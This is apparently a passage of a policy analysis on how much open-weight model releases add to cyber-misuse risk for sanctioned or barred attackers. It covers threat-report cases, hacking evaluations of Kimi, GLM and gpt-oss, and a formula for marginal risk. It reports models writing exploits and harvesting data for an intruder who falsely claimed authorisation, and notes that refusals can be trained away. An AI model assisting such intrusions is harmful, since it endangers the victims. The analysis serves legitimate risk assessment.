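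North Korea's hackers have also used Gemini. One group, UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, asked it where users' wallet applications keep their data. But many North Koreans who earn money online for the government live abroad. They pose as freelance programmers from other countries and take remote jobs with foreign companies. According to a 2022 US government advisory, most were in China and Russia, which the American providers also block, and smaller numbers were in Africa and Southeast Asia.

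A North Korean programmer in Vietnam faces no regional block from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. One in China may be able to avoid the block by working through a laptop that an accomplice keeps running in an American home, so that his requests come from an American IP address. US sanctions still bar both men, but a provider can enforce that bar only if it discovers who they are, and these workers make their living by posing as other people. They may therefore have as much access as any other freelancer, even though a list of supported countries would suggest they have none.

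The evidence is thinnest for sanctioned non-state groups. The closest case is the weapons cell in northern Yemen that used Claude Code, and Anthropic has not said which organisation, if any, was behind it. A group like Hezbollah has no national AI company, so if it wants a model that nobody else can monitor or switch off, it depends on foreign open-weight releases. It also has less money for hardware than a state. Researchers told Bloomberg that they had yet to see hackers, including state-backed groups, use Moonshot's powerful Kimi K3, which they believe costs too much to run. A small armed group would probably have to settle for a smaller model or pay a host, which could ban it.

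| Actor | Models made at home | Regional block | Recorded use of AI | Need for foreign open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state unit | Several strong ones, open and closed | Yes | DeepSeek, Qwen, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Low |
| Russian state unit | Yes, but absent from these cases | Yes | Qwen, Claude | Moderate to high |
| Iranian state unit | No evidence in these cases | Yes | Claude, Gemini | High, if it loses its accounts |
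| North Korean hackers and programmers | No evidence in these cases | Depends on where they work | Gemini | High for secret work, lower for ordinary freelance work |
| Sanctioned non-state group | None | Depends on the country | Possibly Claude, if the Yemeni cell belonged to one | High for private use |

The last column is a judgement. Most of the foreign releases relevant to the last four actors now come from China, so if an American developer withholds its weights, these actors still have the Chinese models.

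### Does ordinary hacking still need the best models?

All of this would matter less if open-weight models were already good enough for what attackers want to do. Uren (2026) argues in the Lawfare newsletter *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that they are good enough for straightforward hacking, and that trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors therefore cannot succeed.

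Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS obtained his working files. He was careless enough to edit his CV on the server he was attacking from, and his prompts were often vague, but the models supplied the missing details, researched exposed services, wrote exploit code and harvested data. He told them the work was authorised, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Neither model was still at the frontier by June 2026, and Uren writes that the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer.

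The man was also barred from Claude, because Anthropic does not serve Ethiopia, but he used it anyway.

The last step, from Claude to Qwen, is the weak point because nobody in the example used an open-weight model. Uren's claim about Qwen is therefore a prediction. He also says that attackers cannot yet simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, and that expert users are the ones who benefit. The man in Addis Ababa was not an expert and relied on the model for the skill he lacked, so a somewhat weaker model might hinder users like him the most.

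The Zhuhai hacker's logs are a partial test because they record an open-weight model trying to do routine hacking by itself. DeepSeek's agent found 84 installations of the program Langflow and identified one with a known flaw, but it lacked the settings the exploit needed. The agent then searched for a more promising flaw and chose one in n8n, a popular automation tool with 25,209 exposed installations in China. It probed about 40 of them. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the agent found no form it could use without a login and failed to get into any of the installations.

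The hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix equipment and running commands on 11 servers that used another program. Unit 42 blames the agent's failure on the targets' settings and calls the margin narrow. A stronger model might also have failed, or it might have found another way in. Nobody has tried one on these targets, so the result neither confirms nor refutes Uren's prediction.

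Attackers' choices are better evidence for his view. Chinese hackers could pay for Kimi K3, but the ones TeamT5 watches use DeepSeek instead because it is cheaper and refuses less. If they needed the strongest model for their daily work, more of them would presumably pay for it. Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes most attacks as familiar ones that relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. A modest model, or none, has long been enough for such attacks.

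To find unknown flaws, however, the group in Changsha that included two undergraduates built its research programme on Claude, although it could have used any Chinese model. Its automated process took apart the software of network appliances, guessed where the weaknesses were, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies. One such process produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos, so the group did not need the company's best model, but it evidently preferred an American closed model to the free alternatives.

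A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of accessing an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic does not say what the group wanted the model for, and the group may have meant to sell access. Even then, it would have expected someone to pay for something better than the models already available.

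Here, Uren's title claims more than his evidence supports. The debate over Mythos was about finding and exploiting software flaws. An independent evaluation he cites found Kimi 2.5 competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren expects open-weight models to reach Mythos's level, and they may. Until they do, a barred group that hunts for unknown flaws has much more to gain from a new open-weight release than a group that sends phishing emails.

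## How far do the available open-weight models trail closed ones?

An open-weight release that trails closed models adds little for an attacker who can use the closed ones. An attacker who is barred from closed models and has no way around the ban gains whatever the release can do beyond the best open-weight or domestic model they already have. That gain can be large even when the release is well behind the closed models.

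In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had it attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 got as far as step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in June. On this test, K3 offers nothing to a criminal with full use of the closed models, but a group that had been relying on GLM-5.2 would get six steps further.

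However, few criminals have full use of the closed models. The two institutes ran those models with their safeguards switched off, but the versions on sale have them on, so an ordinary paying customer might also gain something from K3.

### gpt-oss against both kinds of model

OpenAI made both comparisons in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, though only for biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) investigated the worst an attacker could do with the weights by modifying the model themselves. They trained it to stop refusing, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They assumed an attacker with technical skill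 and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have built such a model from scratch.

They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions on creating a biological threat | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
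| ProtocolQA: finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench: working out why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser; the other two not tested |
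| Hacking: capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks | Level or worse | Not tested |

The o3 results apply to a customer who can get o3 to answer anything. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what a persistent user might get by tricking the model or splitting up a question. This assumes effective access of nearly 100%. A customer whom o3 refused would have gained more from gpt-oss than these results suggest.

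The comparison with other open-weight models matters more for an actor barred from closed models, and it shows a small gain. It may overstate that gain, because the rival models did not get the same extra training. In the fairest comparison, which used the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most tests.

The hacking results don't compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models. The team used o3 as the only baseline because even the best released models were well below the level that OpenAI's safety policy treats as high-risk. That baseline is enough for assessing attackers who have o3, since gpt-oss never beat it, but it doesn't show how much gpt-oss improved on R1 or Kimi K2 for attackers who had only those. The omission hardly mattered in 2025, because every model tested scored zero on the simulated networks without hints, but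 it would matter a good deal today.

### Four to seven months behind

AISI measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding the closed model it most resembles in performance and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put it at six to ten months.

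Part of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Because there are only eight expert tasks, the finding is least certain at the expert level, which matters most to groups hunting for unknown flaws.

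The rest comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish by itself. One of them is The Last Ones, the 32-step network that K3 also attacked. It has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The open-weight models did worse here. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new.

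AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Experienced hackers in a barred group could keep the plan on track and do the hard steps themselves, so such a group might get more out of GLM-5.2 than the model achieves alone. But these ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would probably stop any of these models sooner.

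The open-weight models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Open-weight model | Closed model compared | A range attempt of 100 million tokens (pieces of text) | A short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 against $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

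An attacker could run more than 40 short tasks with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model, but only where failure has no consequences for the attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The prices in the table are for the developers' own online services, where the developer can ban a customer. A group that runs its own copy pays for chips instead.

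AISI presents the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can expect the hacking skills of today's best closed models to become freely available within months. The lag does not reliably show how much a barred actor gains from any one release, because open-weight models improve unevenly. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but CAISI found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 in every field it tested. Someone who already had V3.1 gained little from the newer model.

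AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar lag of four to eight months for AI in general, based on outside data. In biology, open-weight and closed models may differ as much in refusals as in ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, and anyone who runs their own copy can bypass the remaining safeguards.

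### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its measurement whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But these scores include credit for partial progress, and K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A barred group that needed a finished exploit of this kind would therefore have gained less from K3 than its eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 suggests.

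K3's other results were more impressive. It completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which tested a self-hosted copy, found K3 particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

Its successor, K3.1 Pro, performs about as well as the closed model Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so AISI considers the lag broadly unchanged. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports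 that one of the networks had antivirus software running on every machine, and puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, and only vetted partners can use that model. A criminal with a paid account may well find K3.1 Pro more useful for attacking a network than the filtered Fable 5 or any other closed model he can buy. An analyst who knew only that open-weight models were about five months behind would miss this possible gain.

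Uren's prediction that open-weight models would reach Mythos's level has come true for attacks on simulated networks. Those simulations do not test how well a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and a group barred from closed models might still find K3.1 Pro weaker than Mythos at that task.

### Removing attack material from the training data

K3.1 Pro is less capable at hacking than it could have been. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

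It then compared versions trained with and without this material on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version.

This kind of measure also affects users whom no provider can ban. Attackers can cheaply train away an open-weight model's refusals because the knowledge it refuses to share is still in the weights. To undo Moonshot's cuts, an attacker would have to teach the model what it had not learned, which takes suitable data, expertise and, for a model this large, a lot of computing power. The limit applies equally to a Russian intelligence unit and a fraud gang, and also to defenders who download the model to check their own software.

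The cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had only a small effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores from the same test: 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test may have had only 21 tasks. If so, the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. Its improvement over K3 is too large to dismiss as chance.

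OpenAI had tried something similar with gpt-oss, roughly halving several sets of biology-related training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model without that reduction, and found no substantial effect on biology tests. Models probably pick up some of these abilities from general science and coding, so removing the obviously dangerous material leaves much of the ability. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges even after Moonshot's cuts.

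Moonshot defended the release mainly by comparing it with closed models. According to Maier, the company holds that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison is relevant to people who can use those models, but V4.1-Flash is the better comparison for a barred group. On Moonshot's test, a group that already had V4.1-Flash would gain nothing from K3.1 Pro, while one that had only K3 would go from solving a third of the tasks to four fifths.

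### Running the largest models

Free weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another name for weights), stored at about four bits each, or roughly 1.4 terabytes in total. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token it produces, which reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may use a different set. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 18 H100s are needed to hold the weights, not counting the memory used while the model runs. K3.1 Pro is about as demanding, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with further training.

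An intelligence service can afford this. The lag of four to seven months that AISI reports applies to the leading open-weight models, so attackers who can afford to run only smaller ones are further behind. K3's licence is unlikely to stop attackers. TechInformed reports that it sets conditions for large companies that sell access to the model but exempts internal use.

A new US rule on rented computing power took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies.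 These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The 18 chips that can hold one copy of K3 come to about 2% of the threshold. A barred group could rent enough chips for 40 copies, each able to handle many requests at once, and stay below the threshold.

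The rule could still affect a small renter. The threshold appears to apply to all the computing power that a data centre, or a set of linked data centres, supplies to such companies, so a small Chinese firm might lose its service because the same operator also supplies a large one. But the rule, like Anthropic's ownership rule, depends on knowing who the customer is, and a front company with no visible parent in a listed country would probably escape it.

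Chinese developers that rent large numbers of chips abroad for training are the most exposed to the rule. Data centres that already supply them above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so any effect on new models will take time to appear. If the rule slows those developers, a Russian or Iranian unit that relies on their models would wait longer for a better one.

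## How can marginal risk be calculated for each kind of attacker?

The marginal risk of an open-weight release for one kind of attacker depends mostly on how often that attacker gets help from closed models and how much better the new model is than whatever the attacker uses otherwise. A short formula combines these two factors. The worked examples use invented numbers because nobody has measured most of the real ones.

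*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the chance that the whole chain succeeds, and the harm if it does. A group that makes 100 attempts a year, succeeds in 30% of them and does $50,000 of damage with each success causes an expected $1.5 million of harm a year. A new model could change any of the three factors. The simplest calculation holds the number of attempts and the harm per success constant, and estimates only the change in the chance of success.

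### The formula

Four quantities describe an attacker:

- q is its effective access to closed models.
- s_closed is its chance of success when the closed model helps.
- s_new is its chance of success with the new open-weight model.
- s_old is its chance of success with the best alternative it already has.

The value of s_new should come from tests on a copy of the model with its refusals trained away, even when the attacker is unskilled. Tse and colleagues point out that unskilled users don't have to modify a model themselves, since a more capable team can publish a version without safeguards.

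Suppose that the closed model is the best of the three and the attacker's old one is the worst, and that the attacker uses the best model it can get for each task. Before the release, the closed model helps with a share q of the tasks, and the attacker falls back on the old model for the rest. Its average chance of success is:

q × s_closed + (1 − q) × s_old

The release changes nothing for the tasks on which the closed model helps, because the closed model is still better. On the other tasks the new model replaces the old one, so the average becomes:

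q × s_closed + (1 − q) × s_new

Subtracting the first expression from the second cancels the closed-model term and leaves:

added chance of success per attempt = (1 − q) × (s_new − s_old)

As long as the closed model is stronger than the new model, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the marginal risk.

If the new model is no better than the attacker's old one, the release adds no risk, whatever the value of q. If the new model also beats the closed one, the attacker gains on every task, and the formula needs a second term, q × (s_new − s_closed). This second case can arise even when a closed model reserved for vetted partners is stronger than the release, because s_closed refers to a model the attacker could use with an account.

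### Four attackers

Let s_closed be 0.50, s_new 0.40 and s_old 0.30. Using the same values for several attackers isolates the effect of access, although real attackers would also differ in skill and money.

Criminals with paid accounts, whose requests the closed model always answers, have a q of 1, so the release adds (1 − 1) × 0.10 = 0 to their chance of success. A militant group that refuses to send its plans to anyone else's computers has a q of 0, so the release adds the full 0.10 to its chance of success.

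Hacking contractors who use resold accounts fall in between, with a q of 0.6. Before the release, their chance of success is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.42. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 0.46, an increase of 0.04.

The last attacker is a state unit whose own country's model gives it a 0.42 chance of success. The new model would give it only a 0.40 chance, so the release does not raise the unit's chance of success at any value of q.

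| Attacker | q | s_old | Added chance per attempt | Attempts a year | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals with paid accounts | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Militant group | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 50 | 5 |
| Contractors with resold accounts | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 300 | 12 |
| State unit with a domestic model | Any | 0.42 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1,450 | 17 |

An analyst who assumed all four had full access to closed models would conclude that the release adds no successes. An analyst who assumed all four had no access, and had only the 0.30 model, would multiply 1,450 attempts by 0.10 and get 145, more than eight times the correct total. Of the 128 excess successes, 100 come from treating the paying criminals as if they had no accounts, 18 from ignoring the contractors' resold accounts, and 10 from ignoring the state's own model.

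*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. It assumes that every attacker has complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing attackers who use AI fully with attackers who hardly use it. But anyone who reused the assumption to assess an open release weaker than the closed models would set q to 1 for every attacker and find no marginal risk.

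*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead assumes that AI adds twice as much harm if a developer publishes a model's weights as it does if the developer sells public access to the model. It applies this factor to all five of its tiers of attacker. A criminal who is already well served by the API would then gain proportionally as much from the weights as a military unit that is barred from it. Judging by the formula, no single factor would be right for every tier.

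### Weighting successes by harm

Counting successful attacks gives a stolen password the same weight as a sabotaged power station. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each successful attack costs victims $20,000 if the criminals carry it out, $100,000 if the contractors do, and $5 million if either the militant group or the state unit does.

| Attacker | Added successes | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
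|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals with paid accounts | 0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Militant group | 5 | $5 million | $25 million |
| Contractors with resold accounts | 12 | $100,000 | $1.2 million |
| State unit with a domestic model | 0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Total | 17 | | $26.2 million |

The militant group makes about 3% of the attempts and accounts for 95% of the added harm. The contractors would account for more of the added harm than the group only if the group's harm per success were below $240,000.

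Using the average harm per success underestimates the marginal risk here. That average, weighted by each attacker's number of attempts, is about $552,000. Multiplying it by the 17 added successes gives $9.4 million, little more than a third of the correct figure. The result is too low because the attacker that gains the most per attempt is also one of the most destructive.

Real harm may be similarly concentrated. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. But frequent, less damaging attacks can also add up to more harm than rare, severe ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords or take over accounts, with a 10% success rate and $10,000 in damage per success, for a total of $80 billion.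 It assumes only 12 attempts a year to compromise systems on a national scale, with the same success rate and $10 billion in damage per success, for a total of $12 billion.

In that scheme, the two least skilled tiers account for about 73% of the harm that AI adds. However, the inputs were set to add up to a separate estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime, so the large share from unskilled attackers is a modelling choice, not a finding. Without better data, an analyst should try several sets of harm figures and check whether the same kind of attacker ranks highest each time.

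Percentages can mislead as well. In the example, the militant group's successes rise by a third, from 15 to 20, while the contractors' rise by less than a tenth, from 126 to 138. Yet the contractors gain 12 successes and the militant group gains only 5. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, and notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

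### How bans and releases affect each other

Suppose closed-model providers get better at finding resold accounts, which cuts the contractors' effective access from 0.6 to 0.2. The table gives the contractors' chance of success in each case.

| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.2 | Reduction from better bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the release | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| With the release | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
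| Increase from the release | 0.04 | 0.08 | |

Better bans double the marginal risk of the release, from 0.04 to 0.08 per attempt, because the contractors now depend on their fallback model for 80% of their tasks instead of 40%. Across 300 attempts, the release adds 24 successes instead of 12. But better bans also reduce the contractors' total successes with the release from 138 to 126 a year. Marginal risk can therefore rise while total risk falls, and a low marginal risk may only mean that the bans are working badly.

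The release also halves the benefit of the bans. Without it, better bans prevent 24 successes a year. With it, they prevent 12. The reduction in the chance of success per attempt is:

cut in q × (s_closed − chance of success with the fallback model)

With the fallback, the contractors' chance of success is 0.30 before the release and 0.40 afterwards, so losing the closed model lowers their chance on each affected task by 0.20 before the release and by only 0.10 after it. The strength of the closed model does matter here. If an open-weight model equals the closed one on a task, banning an account no longer lowers the attacker's chance of success at that task.

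If the release and the better bans happen in the same year, the contractors are still at 0.42 afterward. The closed-model providers would be right that the release cancelled out their work, though the open-weight developer would also be right that attacks had not become more successful.

A provider might respond to the release by spending less on bans, since they now achieve less. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports a similar idea in some companies' safety frameworks, which let them weaken their own protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If the provider in the example let q rise from 0.2 back to 0.6 because of the release, the contractors' chance of success would go from 0.34 before the release to 0.46 after it. The release would then have added 0.12, rather than the 0.08 that the formula gives with q fixed at 0.2.

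### Refusals and difficult steps

The paying criminals in the example get every answer they want, which is unrealistic for dangerous tasks. If the closed model reliably refuses 30% of their requests, their q is 0.7 and the release adds 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.10, or 30 successes. The total rises from 17 to 47, and the criminals now gain more successes than the other three attackers combined, as they would at any q below 0.83. A modest refusal rate for a large group of customers can therefore add as much to marginal risk as a complete ban on a small group, before weighting by harm.

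Refusal rates also vary by task, so using a single average for q can give the wrong answer. Suppose an attacker divides its work equally between writing phishing emails and writing exploits. The closed model helps with 95% of the emails and 25% of the exploits, for an average q of 0.6. The new open-weight model raises the chance of success by 0.02 for emails and 0.20 for exploits, an average of 0.11. Multiplying the averages gives 0.4 × 0.11, or 0.044. Calculating each task separately and then averaging gives about 0.076, over 70% more, because the new model helps more with exploits, which the closed model refuses more often.

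The problem is worse when an attack requires several steps to succeed in turn. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the chances of success at each step. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 90% chance at each with a closed model's help, the whole attack works 59% of the time. If the model refuses to help with one step and the chance there falls to 50%, the attack works only 33% of the time, so losing help with one step eliminates almost half the attacker's successes. An open-weight model that raised the chance at that step to 80% would bring the whole attack back up to 52%. For such attacks, an analyst should estimate access and ability at the hardest steps instead of averaging over all of them.

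An open-weight release can add risk even for an attacker with full access to a closed model, because the attacker may combine the two. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company has increasingly disrupted users who appeared to rely on several models. The formula's zero for attackers with full access is therefore better read as a minimum.

### More attempts after a release

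The formula also assumes that attackers try equally often with and without the new model. If the release makes attacks cheaper or easier, they may try more. The number of added successes then has two parts:

(original attempts × added chance of success) + (extra attempts × their chance of success)

If the contractors make 10% more attempts, the extra 30 attempts produce about 14 successes at a success rate of 0.46. Adding these to the original 12 more than doubles the estimate, to about 26. The new model is no improvement for the criminals with full access, but even they might attack more if running a model on their own computers saved them money or removed the risk of a ban. At their success rate of 0.50, a 2% rise in attempts would add 10 successes.

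But the extra attempts may come from less capable people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes that attackers who already exploit chains of unknown flaws against well-defended organisations succeed 20% of the time, while the additional attempts that AI makes possible succeed 1% of the time. Thirty extra attempts at that rate would produce less than one success on average, so the estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on who makes them.

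Analysts know little about this part of the calculation. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) held the number of attempts fixed for simplicity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues let it vary, along with the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and found that all four contributed to the increase in risk across their scenarios. When they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates on one scenario, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities.

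### Uncertain and changing access

Evidence from resellers and threat reports shows that many barred actors get into closed models, but it doesn't show what share of their harmful tasks they complete there, so q should be estimated as a range. If the contractors' q is between 0.2 and 0.9, the release adds 24 successes for them at the low end of that range and 3 at the high end. For all four attackers together, it adds 29 at the low end and 8 at the high end.

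Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend giving every input a most likely value and a range, then running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input from its range and calculates the risk. The results show how likely different totals are, which is more informative than a single figure that looks precise.

Trying different values also shows where better evidence would help most. Varying the contractors' q across its whole range moves the harm-weighted total only between $25.3 million and $27.4 million. If the militant group's q turned out to be 0.5 instead of 0, its share would fall from $25 million to $12.5 million. An analyst with time to investigate only one attacker's access should therefore choose the militants, even though the contractors attack six times as often.

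Access also changes over time. Suppose the contractors have a q of 0.9 for eight months, then lose all their accounts and have a q of 0 for the remaining four. Their average q is still 0.6 and, if they attack at a steady rate, the release still adds 12 successes. But 10 of the 12 come in the four months after the ban, when the new model lets the group keep working. If the contractors could postpone their attacks until they had new accounts, the release would add fewer successes.

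Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can also weaken once a model is public, because many more people look for ways around them and may share what they find. They simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that works on every request. With their illustrative inputs, the risk took three months to pass the level the developer considered acceptable. Such a jailbreak of a closed model lowers the marginal risk of an open-weight release, because attackers who can get anything from the closed model gain less from a weaker open one.

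The developer of an open-weight model cannot take the weights back, so it also has to consider attackers' future access to closed models. If closed-model providers improve their bans a year after the release, q falls and attackers rely more on the open-weight model.

Attackers' alternatives also improve over time. If another developer would have published an equally good open-weight model four months later, the release only gives attackers a four-month head start, and only about six of the 17 added successes a year would be due to it. This adjustment is reasonable if the rival's plans are well established, but companies could abuse it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

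The formula also covers a series of releases. If five successive open-weight models each raise the militant group's chance of success by 0.02, each adds one success over 50 attempts, and together they add five. When q stays constant, the total increase equals (1 − q) times the difference in s between the last model and what the attacker had before the first. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI companies are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and recommends that they state which baseline they use. An analyst can calculate marginal risk against both baselines by running the formula once with the attacker's current model as s_old and once with the tools it had before modern AI.

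### What analysts can measure today

Differences in ability between models are the easiest input to measure, because anyone with the weights can test two open-weight models on the same simulated network. But most published tests are too small to measure these differences reliably. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that a model which completes an attack in two of ten tries could have a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Testers would need roughly 350 attempts with each model to have a good chance of telling a 40% success rate from a 30% one.

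An attack that succeeds in a test may fail against a real target. For attacks in which criminals take over a company's whole network, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two estimates of the chance of success: 60% from a simulated network, and 8.4% from multiplying expert estimates for each step. This gap is larger than most of the differences between models that an analyst would want to study.

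Providers could measure much of q with a method that Clymer and colleagues propose. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain per hour of effort. The testers keep their accounts, but each time they would have been banned, the developer adds to their recorded effort the time an attacker would need to get a new account. A second team estimates this time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the testers cannot use.

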